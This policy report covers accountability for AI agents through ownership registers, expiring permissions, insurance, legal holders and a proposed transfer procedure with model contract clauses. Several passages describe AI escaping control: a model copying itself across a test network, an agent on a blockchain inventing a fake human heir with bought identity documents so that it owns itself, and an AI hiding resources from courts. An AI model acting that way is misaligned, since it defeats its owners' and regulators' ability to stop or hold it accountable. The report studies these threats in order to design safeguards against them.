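Financial regulators already have a worldwide register that can track a company through a merger. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. Regulators created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had struggled to work out which firms were exposed to which others. Anyone can search the database for free. Each entry gives the organisation's official name and address and, where available, its parent companies.

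When one company merges into another, the LEI database keeps the old company's entry, marks it as inactive and adds the successor. If the refund agent's register entry contained the retailer's LEI, a customer could still find the surviving company after a merger, even if nobody had updated the agent's entry.

The legal entity identifier (LEI) would not help in the same way after an asset sale. The retailer and the buyer would both still exist, each with its own code, and neither would be the other's successor. The LEI database tracks organisations but not what they own, and if the retailer later dissolved, it might show only that the retailer had closed. An agent register would therefore need its own dated record of transfers, with an LEI for each owner.

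The LEI also shows that refusing to deal with unregistered parties can work. Since January 2018, EU rules have barred investment firms from making many kinds of trade for a client that should have an LEI but does not. Registrations rose sharply as the date approached, but regulators relaxed the rule for the first six months because many clients were not ready.

Companies are supposed to confirm their details every year, but many let their entries lapse. A lapsed code still identifies the company, so the lapse mainly serves as a warning that the details may be out of date. That is sensible for a company, which still exists after missing a renewal, but an agent that pays out money needs a stronger safeguard than a warning that nobody reads.

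A newer version, the verifiable LEI, is a signed digital credential that can also confirm a named person's role in a company. It could connect an agent to both its accountable entity and its responsible officer.

| Scheme | What an entry connects | Who can find the name | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AULA | An agent and its legal owner | The registrar, and businesses the agent deals with | Design; simulations under way |
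| GovTech's register | A government agent and the officer responsible | Government agencies | In development in November 2026 |
| China's scheme | An agent and a verified person or organisation | An authority with records from two government bodies | Built by July 2026, before its launch |
| Legal Entity Identifier | An organisation, its parents and its successor | Anyone | In use worldwide |

### How often a permission should expire

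An expiring permission is authority that an agent loses on a set date unless its accountable entity renews it. With shorter periods, a company finds orphaned agents sooner but spends more on renewals. The formula below is this report's own illustration of that trade-off. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has tested it on real agents.

Let *c* be the cost of one renewal, *T* the number of years between renewals, *r* the average number of times a year that the agent loses its owner, and *h* the harm it would do in a full year without an owner.

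The company renews the agent's permissions 1/*T* times a year, which costs *c*/*T*. The agent can lose its owner at any point between two renewals, so on average it runs without one for *T*/2 before its permissions expire. The expected harm is therefore *rhT*/2 a year.

Yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

As *T* gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best period.

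*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

Suppose a renewal takes $50 of the responsible officer's time, the refund agent loses its owner once every five years on average (*r* = 0.2), and an unowned agent does $1,000 of harm a day (*h* = $365,000). The best renewal period is then about 13.5 days. The company would spend about $1,350 a year on renewals and expect to lose about the same amount each year in harm.

Suppose each renewal also has a 1% chance of stopping the agent by mistake, and that a stop costs $10,000 in staff time and delayed refunds. This adds an expected $100 to the cost of each renewal, which raises *c* to $150 and the best period to about 23 days.

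| Time between renewals | Yearly cost without mistaken stops | Yearly cost with mistaken stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $18,350 | $54,850 |
| 14 days | $2,700 | $5,300 |
| 23 days | $3,100 | $4,700 |
| 90 days | $9,200 | $9,600 |
| 1 year | $36,550 | $36,650 |

A company would have to guess *r*, and probably *h* as well, but the square root in the formula reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If its guess for *h* is four times too high, it will renew twice as often as it should, and its yearly cost will be only 25% above the minimum. The formula also supports different periods for different agents. An agent that does a hundredth of the harm, such as one that drafts internal notes, could go about 135 days between renewals.

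### When renewal fails

#### Approval without looking

The formula assumes that a renewal always reveals a missing owner, but somebody who gets a reminder every two weeks may click "renew" without thinking. If each renewal has only a 50% chance of revealing a missing owner, the average time without an owner rises from half a renewal period to one and a half, or from about 7 days to about 20 in the refund example. The formula would then give a renewal period of 8 days, but more frequent reminders would probably make people even less careful.

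AULA would not prevent this. Blycha and colleagues accept that a person can approve something without evaluating it. The system would record who gave the approval, which might help a court later, but the agent would keep running.

A better response is to make renewals less frequent and harder to fake. The responsible officer could have to review five recent refusals and show that the stop button works. If this raised the cost of each renewal from $50 to $200, the best interval between renewals would double to 27 days. An officer who had moved to the warehouse department and lost access to the refund system would be unable to complete the check.

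Companies may also automate renewals, but an automatic renewal would show only that the renewal program still works, not whether a person is responsible for the agent. Automation works well for website certificates, which let a browser verify that it has reached the right site, because they only need to show who controls a website. Their maximum life fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days by 2029, partly to encourage website operators to automate renewal.

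#### Sudden stops

In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software left tens of millions of mobile phone customers in Britain and Japan without data or other services for hours, even though the equipment had not broken. Agents with expiring permissions could fail in the same way. If many credentials expired on the same day, a fault at the register could stop all of those agents at once.

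An agent can lose its authority in stages. AULA allows an owner to narrow what an agent may do when a complete stop would cause serious loss. The refund agent could first lose the power to pay or refuse refunds but keep collecting requests for staff to decide. An agent that controls boilers should fall back to a safe fixed temperature.

Expiry warnings should go to the company's legal department or another permanent office as well as to the responsible officer, who may have left. Issuers can also spread expiry dates across the month.

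#### Wrong entries that someone keeps renewing

Expiry removes entries that everyone has forgotten, but it does not correct a false entry that someone keeps renewing. After the June sale, the retailer's finance department might keep renewing the refund agent's entry because the reminder still arrives with the bills. The register would then show the retailer as the owner, and the recent renewal date would make the entry look reliable.

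Before renewing an agent's credential, the issuer needs evidence that does not come from the person requesting the renewal. It could check that the company still exists, that the responsible officer still works there, and that the same company holds the account at the payment processor. A sale should also end the old credential immediately, even if it has not expired.

### Agents that never register

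A register can't directly control an agent whose owner ignores the register. Blycha and colleagues rely on registered businesses to refuse unregistered agents, and they expect the register to reduce harm more as the share of registered agents grows. They report that the banks furthest ahead in using agents already block other companies' agents from customer accounts, because the banks cannot tell what the customer has authorised.

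Early adopters may lose money. If only one payment processor demands registration, retailers can switch to a competitor. A legal requirement or an industry-wide agreement would remove the competitors' advantage, as the EU's rule did for LEIs.

A business also has to recognise when it is dealing with an agent. As long as the refund agent uses the team leader's login, the payment processor has no reason to ask for an agent's credential. The retailer would first have to stop agents from using human logins, and the processor would have to look for signs of automation, such as hundreds of refunds a day at all hours.

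Agents that copy themselves would be even harder to control. Blycha and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a small network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into, so the result does not show that the model could do this on a well-protected network. A register could make it harder for the copies to buy computing power or sell their work, but only if the businesses they deal with check it, and it would not stop the copying itself.

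### Agents that nobody can switch off

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) uses fiction to explore what happens when an agent's owner dies and no one else can stop the agent. Its agents run on blockchains, shared records that thousands of independent computers maintain. Each agent has its own digital wallet and earns money to pay for its computing. If the money runs out, the agent stops, but anyone can restart it by sending more, even decades later. Special hardware can also hide the agent's keys from everyone, including the person who set it up.

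Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs AI agents that have their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents.

The fictional part is a technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated February 20, 2035. It would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the register receives proof that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

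Hu and Fangting then looked for ways to defeat their own rules, using language models to help play both sides. They found that a thief could forge a death certificate and take a living person's agents. Someone with a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the profits. An heir might have a reason to kill the owner. Stronger checks would help, but would bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

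In the last attack, the agent becomes its own owner by inventing a person to inherit it. It buys false identity documents for this person, hires people to pass the checks that prove someone is human, and names the invented person as heir. The register then lists a verified human owner who does not exist.

The story isn't evidence of how likely any of this is, but it illustrates a weakness in ordinary registers too. An owner field is only as reliable as the check on the owner. If the owner can be a company, nobody has to invent a person. A new company, like the one that won the auction for Character.AI's platform, could pass an identity check while owning almost nothing.

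An expiring permission works only if somebody can withhold something the agent needs. Hu and Fangting suggest that control over agents on blockchains would have to come from the businesses around them. For example, a company that issues digital dollars could freeze the agent's money, and websites could stop listing its services. The refund agent is far easier to stop because it depends on a cloud host, a rented model and a payment processor, any of which can refuse to serve it. A retailer that moved the same agent onto a blockchain, with its own wallet and with keys that nobody could reach, would give up all three ways of stopping it.

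## A legal holder and a transfer procedure for agents

A register entry has to name a legal person as the agent's holder. A company can hold the agent directly, put it in a subsidiary or hand it to a trustee. Arbel and colleagues propose a fourth holder, the algorithmic corporation, which would need new law.

| Holder | What happens when the business is sold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating company | In an asset sale the agent leaves and the debts normally stay | The seller may dissolve |
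| Subsidiary | A sale of its shares takes the agent, records and debts together | It may own very little |
| Trust | The trustee can keep the agent | The trustee may not understand the agent |
| Algorithmic corporation | The new owner takes over once the change is on a public register | It does not exist yet, and may own very little |

### Companies, subsidiaries and trusts

Suppose the supplier of the boiler agent moves it into a subsidiary, along with $100,000 and the agent's contracts, logs and logins. A fault in the agent ruins tenants' belongings worth $300,000, and the supplier then sells the subsidiary's shares. The sale itself costs the tenants nothing, because the subsidiary still owes them $300,000 and has the logs. But the subsidiary has only $100,000 to pay them with, and neither the supplier nor the new owner normally has to pay the rest.

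A subsidiary cannot take over every duty. If the furniture retailer moved only its refund agent into a subsidiary, the retailer would still owe customers their refunds, because it sold them the furniture. Each subsidiary also needs its own accounts and directors, so a company with 200 agents would do better to group them in subsidiaries that match the parts of the business it might sell.

A trustee holds property for the benefit of other people. An agent held in trust could keep the same legal holder when the business using it was sold, but a bank or law firm acting as trustee would know very little about the agent's work, such as handling refunds or boilers. Trusts are better suited to holding money to pay claims, as they do for the dismantling of nuclear reactors, because a company's other creditors generally cannot take what a trustee holds for somebody else.

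### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Many US states let people form a company without disclosing who owns it, but an A-corp would have to disclose its owners. A change of owner would take effect only when someone recorded it publicly, as with real estate.

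The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as a right to spend up to $100. A bank would check each permission against a public registry before acting on it. After an incident, an investigator could trace the permission back to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp could not argue that an AI had exceeded its authority, because every act done with the certificate would count as the A-corp's own.

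The recording rule is the most useful part for a company sale. If an A-corp held the refund agent, the retailer would remain the A-corp's registered owner until someone recorded the buyer's name, and the A-corp would keep its debts throughout. But the A-corp could also sell the agent to another company and keep the debts, which is the same problem that asset sales have.

Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to what they had invested. They think that this would encourage people to use A-corps and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if they had given the A-corp too little money or used it for fraud. If experience showed that owners should bear more, the law could remove the limit. Until then, a court would have to decide, after the harm was done, how much money would have been enough,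 and the owners might already have taken the profits.

They expect some businesses to insist on dealing with A-corps, but think the law must eventually require A-corps, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. Agents taking significant actions would have to present credentials, and businesses would have to check those credentials or risk sharing the liability. A lighter version of the requirement would cover only riskier fields, such as finance and health care.

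Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that they attribute human desires to software. They reply that an AI that needs money and computing power to finish a task will tend to avoid losing them, whether or not it feels anything. The second is that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do harm. They reply that A-corps would keep those resources where courts can monitor and confiscate them. The third is that AI-run companies might come to own much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax these companies and redistribute the money.

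The answer about hidden aims is the least convincing, because an AI planning harm would have good reason to keep some of its resources outside the A-corp. An A-corp would still need a responsible officer, because an owner can be listed in a registry without knowing how to stop a boiler agent.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects the care that people and companies take. Someone who can lose only $100,000 has too little reason to prevent a loss of $300,000.

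Suppose the boiler agent has a 20% chance of causing $300,000 of damage in a year, and a $20,000 test would cut the chance to 5%. The test is worth doing because it prevents $45,000 of expected damage. The table shows the owners' expected cost, assuming they pay for the test and an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| Who runs the agent | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
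| A company that can pay $300,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| A subsidiary with $100,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| The same subsidiary with full insurance, if the insurer checks for the test | $60,000 | $35,000 |

The subsidiary's owners save $5,000 by skipping the test. The test would be worth the money to them only if the subsidiary had more than about $133,000 to lose.

A minimum capital rule could require the subsidiary to own $150,000. Its owners would then pay for the test, though the tenants would still lose half their money after an accident. A $300,000 minimum would protect the tenants fully but could exclude useful businesses. An agent that earned $50,000 a year would more than cover the $35,000 for the test and the expected damage, but a small firm might not have $300,000 to set aside. Shavell (2005) warns about this effect in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

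Compulsory insurance would let the small firm pay $15,000 a year instead. Shavell finds that such insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how much care the companies take, and less careful if insurers cannot. If the insurer could not tell whether the firm had run the test, it would charge the same premium either way, so the firm would save $20,000 by skipping the test.

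The subsidiary's owners are unlikely to insure voluntarily, because insurance and the test would cost them $35,000, while doing neither would cost $20,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more generally that a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against debts it can already escape. It cites strong evidence from environmental liability that companies behave this way, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. Evidence from the Texas bond rule for oil producers is consistent with this, but nobody has measured the effect for AI agents.

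Liability insurance also has to continue after a sale. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the retailer cancelled such a policy in June, the policy would not cover a claim made in October about something the agent did in March. A seller can buy run-off cover when the deal closes, which extends the time for claims about earlier acts, often by several years.

A parent company can also guarantee its subsidiary's debts. The boiler supplier would then have $300,000 at stake again and a reason to pay for the test. The guarantee should last until a buyer replaces it with one at least as good. Few parent companies will offer a guarantee unprompted, since they often use subsidiaries to limit their losses. A large landlord could insist on one before signing a contract, but the tenants cannot.

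### AI insurance in 2026

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most insurance for agents is "silent", meaning that older policies may cover AI because they do not mention it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

Insurers are now removing some of this cover. In January 2026 three standard exclusions became available for US general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the broadest as excluding bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. The standard definition of generative AI covers machine-learning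 systems that can create content or responses, so it probably includes most agents.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed by April to use these exclusions or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. Filings do not show how many customers have an exclusion in their policy, despite the article's title. In July, one of the people who wrote the standard forms told Jergler that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

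The broadest exclusion matters more for the boiler agent than for the refund agent. It removes cover for property damage, including tenants' ruined belongings. A wrongly refused refund is a debt under a sales contract, which general liability insurance does not normally cover anyway.

In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no replacement on the admitted market, which consists of state-licensed insurers. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

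Some insurers are adding cover instead. Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) reports that on December 2 the cyber insurer Coalition announced policy additions that expressly cover AI. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell will sell a separate policy for US businesses that use agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy can apply when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval or produces inaccurate output. It may cover the cost of isolating the agent and preserving evidence, as well as some lost funds and legal claims. A company with no record of what it had authorised an agent to do could struggle to show that the agent had exceeded its scope.

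Separate AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. That would be enough for a furniture retailer, but they describe the policies as expensive and often narrow. They also recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now. Three companies supply more than 80% of the market, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Under such an exclusion, the retailer would have to show from its logs that the fault lay in its own instructions, not in the rented model.

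*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) presents a prototype that pays out automatically from a reserve on a public blockchain when an agent breaks certain promises. The prototype covers only promises that a program can check objectively, and it still missed some violations. A dishonest provider could also make its own agent break a promise and collect the whole reserve before real users claimed. According to the paper, this would work only once because it would ruin the provider's reputation, but a company about to dissolve may no longer care about its reputation.

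*Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes who pays, which insurance can settle, from who is responsible and why. A fully insured agent still needs someone to correct it.

### Agents without an identifiable owner

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues ask what should happen if no one can find an AI's owner. They imagine an AI that pays for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Its code might come from volunteers around the world, so its makers could be hard to identify too.

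One proposal is to borrow from maritime law. A court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to satisfy the claim if the owner does not appear and pay. Similarly, a court could seize an AI's money or "arrest" its core software. The law would have to give the AI some legal duties, but not rights such as voting.

The comparison with ships works better for the AI's money than for its software. A ship is valuable and a port can hold it, whereas a copy of an agent may have no resale value, and other copies can keep running after it is seized. The court would also need the AI's bank or cloud host to cooperate. If victims could claim only from the AI, its owner would have a reason to stay hidden, so a court should keep the owner liable and use seizure as a last resort.

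### The transfer procedure

The following procedure combines mechanisms used elsewhere. The combination is this report's own, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The procedure is meant for agents that can spend money, change records or deal with customers. In it, "holder" means the accountable entity that most recently accepted the agent.

1. The holder keeps a dated record of every copy. The record names the accountable entity, the responsible officer's post and its current occupant, and a default successor that has agreed in advance to stop the agent if the holder fails to. British banks keep similar maps of responsibility.
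2. A new holder takes over only by accepting the agent. Its officer first has to stop and restart the agent and check its decisions on past cases.
3. The last holder to accept the agent stays liable for what it does until another holder accepts it. This is a limited form of trailing liability.
4. The agent's permissions expire every 28 days unless the officer renews them. The agent then enters a safe state, such as collecting refund requests for staff or holding a boiler at a safe temperature.
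5. The logs, instructions and version history go to the new holder. The old holder keeps a copy for as long as people can bring claims, subject to privacy law.
6. In an asset sale, part of the price goes to a trustee to pay claims about the agent's earlier acts. The trustee later returns whatever is left to the seller.

A buyer might delay acceptance to keep the seller liable while collecting the profits. The expiry date limits this, because an agent without an accepted holder soon stops making decisions. The seller also has a reason to hand over the logs and passwords quickly.

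The default successor only has to stop the agent, save its logs and tell customers whom to contact. A large company could appoint its legal department, although an outside firm would be safer because it could still act if the whole company failed. A payment processor or escrow company might take on the role for a fee.

### Model wording

A lawyer would need to adapt these clauses to the deal and the local law. The first set is for a merger agreement and includes the changes needed for an asset sale.

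> 1. Schedule A lists every copy of each AI agent that can spend money, change records or deal with customers, with the copy's holder, responsible officer, default successor, accounts and safe state.
> 2. The receiving company shall appoint a responsible officer for each agent. The officer accepts the agent by stopping and restarting it, reviewing its decisions on the cases in Schedule B, and signing the record. Acceptance cannot take effect before closing.
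> 3. If the receiving company has not accepted an agent by closing, the party operating the agent shall keep it in its safe state until the company accepts it.
> 4. In a merger, the surviving company answers for each agent from closing. In an asset sale, the seller answers for an agent's acts until the buyer accepts it. Anyone the agent harms may enforce this clause.
> 5. In an asset sale, the seller shall deliver the agent's logs, instructions and version history at acceptance, and keep a copy for six years.
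> 6. In an asset sale, the buyer shall pay $[amount] of the price to the trustee. The trustee shall use it to pay claims about the agents' acts before acceptance, and return the remainder to the seller after three years.

The last sentence of clause 4 matters because someone outside a contract usually cannot enforce it, though many legal systems allow this if the contract clearly says so. Even then, the outsider can recover only what the seller is able to pay.

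The second set is for a contract with a supplier that builds or hosts the agent.

> (1) The customer shall hold in its own name every account through which the agent can spend money or change records. (2) The supplier shall copy the agent's logs to the customer every day. Each entry shall identify the model version and instructions in use. (3) The agent's permissions expire every 28 days unless the customer's responsible officer renews them. If they expire, the agent enters its safe state. (4) The supplier shall notify the customer before it replaces the model, transfers this contract or changes owner. If the customer's officer has not accepted the change by the time it takes effect, the agent enters its safe state. (5) When the contract ends, the supplier shall deliver the agent's instructions, settings, memory and test cases in a usable format, and delete the customer's credentials. (6)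 The supplier's indemnity covers acts before the contract ended, whenever the claim is made.

These clauses do not end the agent's permissions when the supplier becomes insolvent, since US bankruptcy law generally stops a party from ending a contract just because the other side has gone bankrupt. Permissions that expire every 28 days, whatever the supplier's finances, should be easier to defend.

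### The refund agent in four events

In the May reorganisation, the company has to assign the refund agent to another post before it dissolves the customer service team. If it forgets, the agent's permissions expire within 28 days, after which it can only collect requests. Staff would then have to decide every request themselves, so they would soon notice that the agent had not been reassigned.

An officer might also discover the faulty 30-day rule during the renewals. Suppose the agent refuses 40 requests a day, four of them wrongly. If the officer reviews five random refusals at each renewal, the chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal is 41% at the first renewal and 96% by the sixth, although the officer still has to recognise the mistake.

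When the retailer changes supplier, it remains the holder. The new model cannot decide refunds until the officer has reviewed its decisions on past cases and recorded the date. If engineers copy the faulty line into the new instructions, the review will reveal it only if those cases include a late delivery.

In the June asset sale, the buyer's officer finds that the agent uses the login of someone who has left the retailer. The buyer has to connect its own payment account before it can accept the agent. If the test cases include late deliveries, the buyer can also correct the rule before it leads to the wrong refusal in September.

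The March customer would claim from the retailer or the trustee. If the parties found the fault before the sale, they could use the logs to estimate the $300,000 owed to earlier customers. Otherwise they might hold back 5% of the $2 million price, which would cover only a third of those claims.

Suppose the retailer goes bankrupt instead, with the $2 million shop, $100,000 in cash and debts of $4 million, including the $300,000 in refunds. If it had put the $100,000 in trust for the customers owed refunds long before the bankruptcy, they would recover about $203,000. If the cash had stayed in the company, they would recover about $158,000. The trust would therefore leave the other creditors with about $45,000 less. The judge could still approve a free and clear sale, but could require the buyer to formally accept the agent and preserve its logs.

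### Testing the procedure on past failures

At Knight Capital, an expiry date on each function could have disabled Power Peg after the firm stopped using it in 2003. An expiry date on the whole trading program would have changed nothing, because Knight used the program every day and would have kept renewing it. A record of every copy of the program might have revealed the server that missed the update, and an officer who had practised stopping the program could have shortened the 45 minutes of trading.

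The procedure would probably have changed nothing at TSB. The bank already had a named officer with written duties, and it had planned a test that would probably have found the fault. Its staff dropped that test, and they could have dropped an acceptance test too. The bank also had no way to reverse the move. Someone outside the project with the power to refuse acceptance might have helped, but only if they had demanded the missing test results.

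Under this procedure, Drift's customers would have had to approve Salesloft as the new holder of their access in 2024. Those who no longer used the chatbot might have let the access lapse, leaving fewer tokens to steal. Active customers would probably have approved the new owner, so the procedure would have changed nothing for them. The thief used the tokens for about ten days in 2025, well within the length of a 28-day permission.

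Character.AI kept its chatbots when Google hired its founders in 2024, so a rule that applied only to transfers would not have covered the deal. The company would still have had to fill any responsible officer's post that the departures left empty. If it had treated the deal as a sale and put 1% of the reported $2.7 billion in trust, the fund would have held $27 million, more than the cash part of either winning bid in December. But the company would not have had to create the fund. The procedure would also have come too late for Sewell Setzer, who died about five months before the Google deal.

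### Objections

Small firms would find the procedure expensive. If each renewal takes $200 of an officer's time, 13 renewals a year cost $2,600. That is reasonable for an agent that could do $1,000 of harm a day if left without an owner, but excessive for one that sorts internal notes. When a business is sold, it may be cheaper to retire a $20,000 agent and build another than to arrange a trustee and an acceptance test. The seller would still need to keep the old logs and pay earlier claims.

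The fund could also deter some sales, because the seller has to wait for part of its money. This delay is the main cost for a seller that expects few claims. The fund is partly meant to make selling and dissolving less attractive, and it does so for a seller that expects many claims. A fixed amount and end date at least let both sides calculate the cost before they sign.

Companies could evade the procedure by copying an agent and recording only one copy. The payment processor could refuse an unrecorded copy that had no valid credential of its own, but a copy that only gave advice might never need one. A company could also set up a new subsidiary for each agent and give it almost no money. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage people from creating too many A-corps, but this works only if the law sets a high enough minimum for capital.

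Bankruptcy law creates the most serious conflict. A fund for customers leaves less for other creditors, and a court may reverse a transfer made shortly before bankruptcy. The automatic stay, which stops most creditors from acting against a bankrupt company or its property, might also prevent a business from cutting off the company's agent. A trust set up early and a routine expiry date reduce these risks, but neither can guarantee the customers priority. Only legislation could do that, and lenders would probably charge more because the customers' claims would rank ahead of theirs.

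### What a company can do alone

| Part of the procedure | Without new legislation | With new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Record and responsible officer | A company can start now | A public register that every company must use |
| Acceptance test | A company can require it for its own staff and buyers | A duty to test before taking over risky agents |
| Liability until acceptance | A seller can promise it by contract | A rule that applies without such a promise |
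| Expiring permissions | A company can set dates for its own agents; other businesses can agree to check them | A duty to refuse agents with expired permissions |
| Logs | A company can copy them daily and transfer them by contract | A minimum retention period for ordinary agents |
| Money for claims | Trusts, guarantees and voluntary insurance | Minimum funds, compulsory insurance and priority in bankruptcy |

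Directors may already have a legal reason to take some of these measures. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. In their view, a responsible director could not approve an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked. Courts have not yet settled how far this duty goes.

The case for legislation is strongest for agents that can injure people or damage property. The retailer's payment processor can demand a named officer, and a large landlord can demand a guarantee, but a tenant has no contract with the supplier of the boiler agent. If that supplier owns too little to pay for an accident, it has little reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it.
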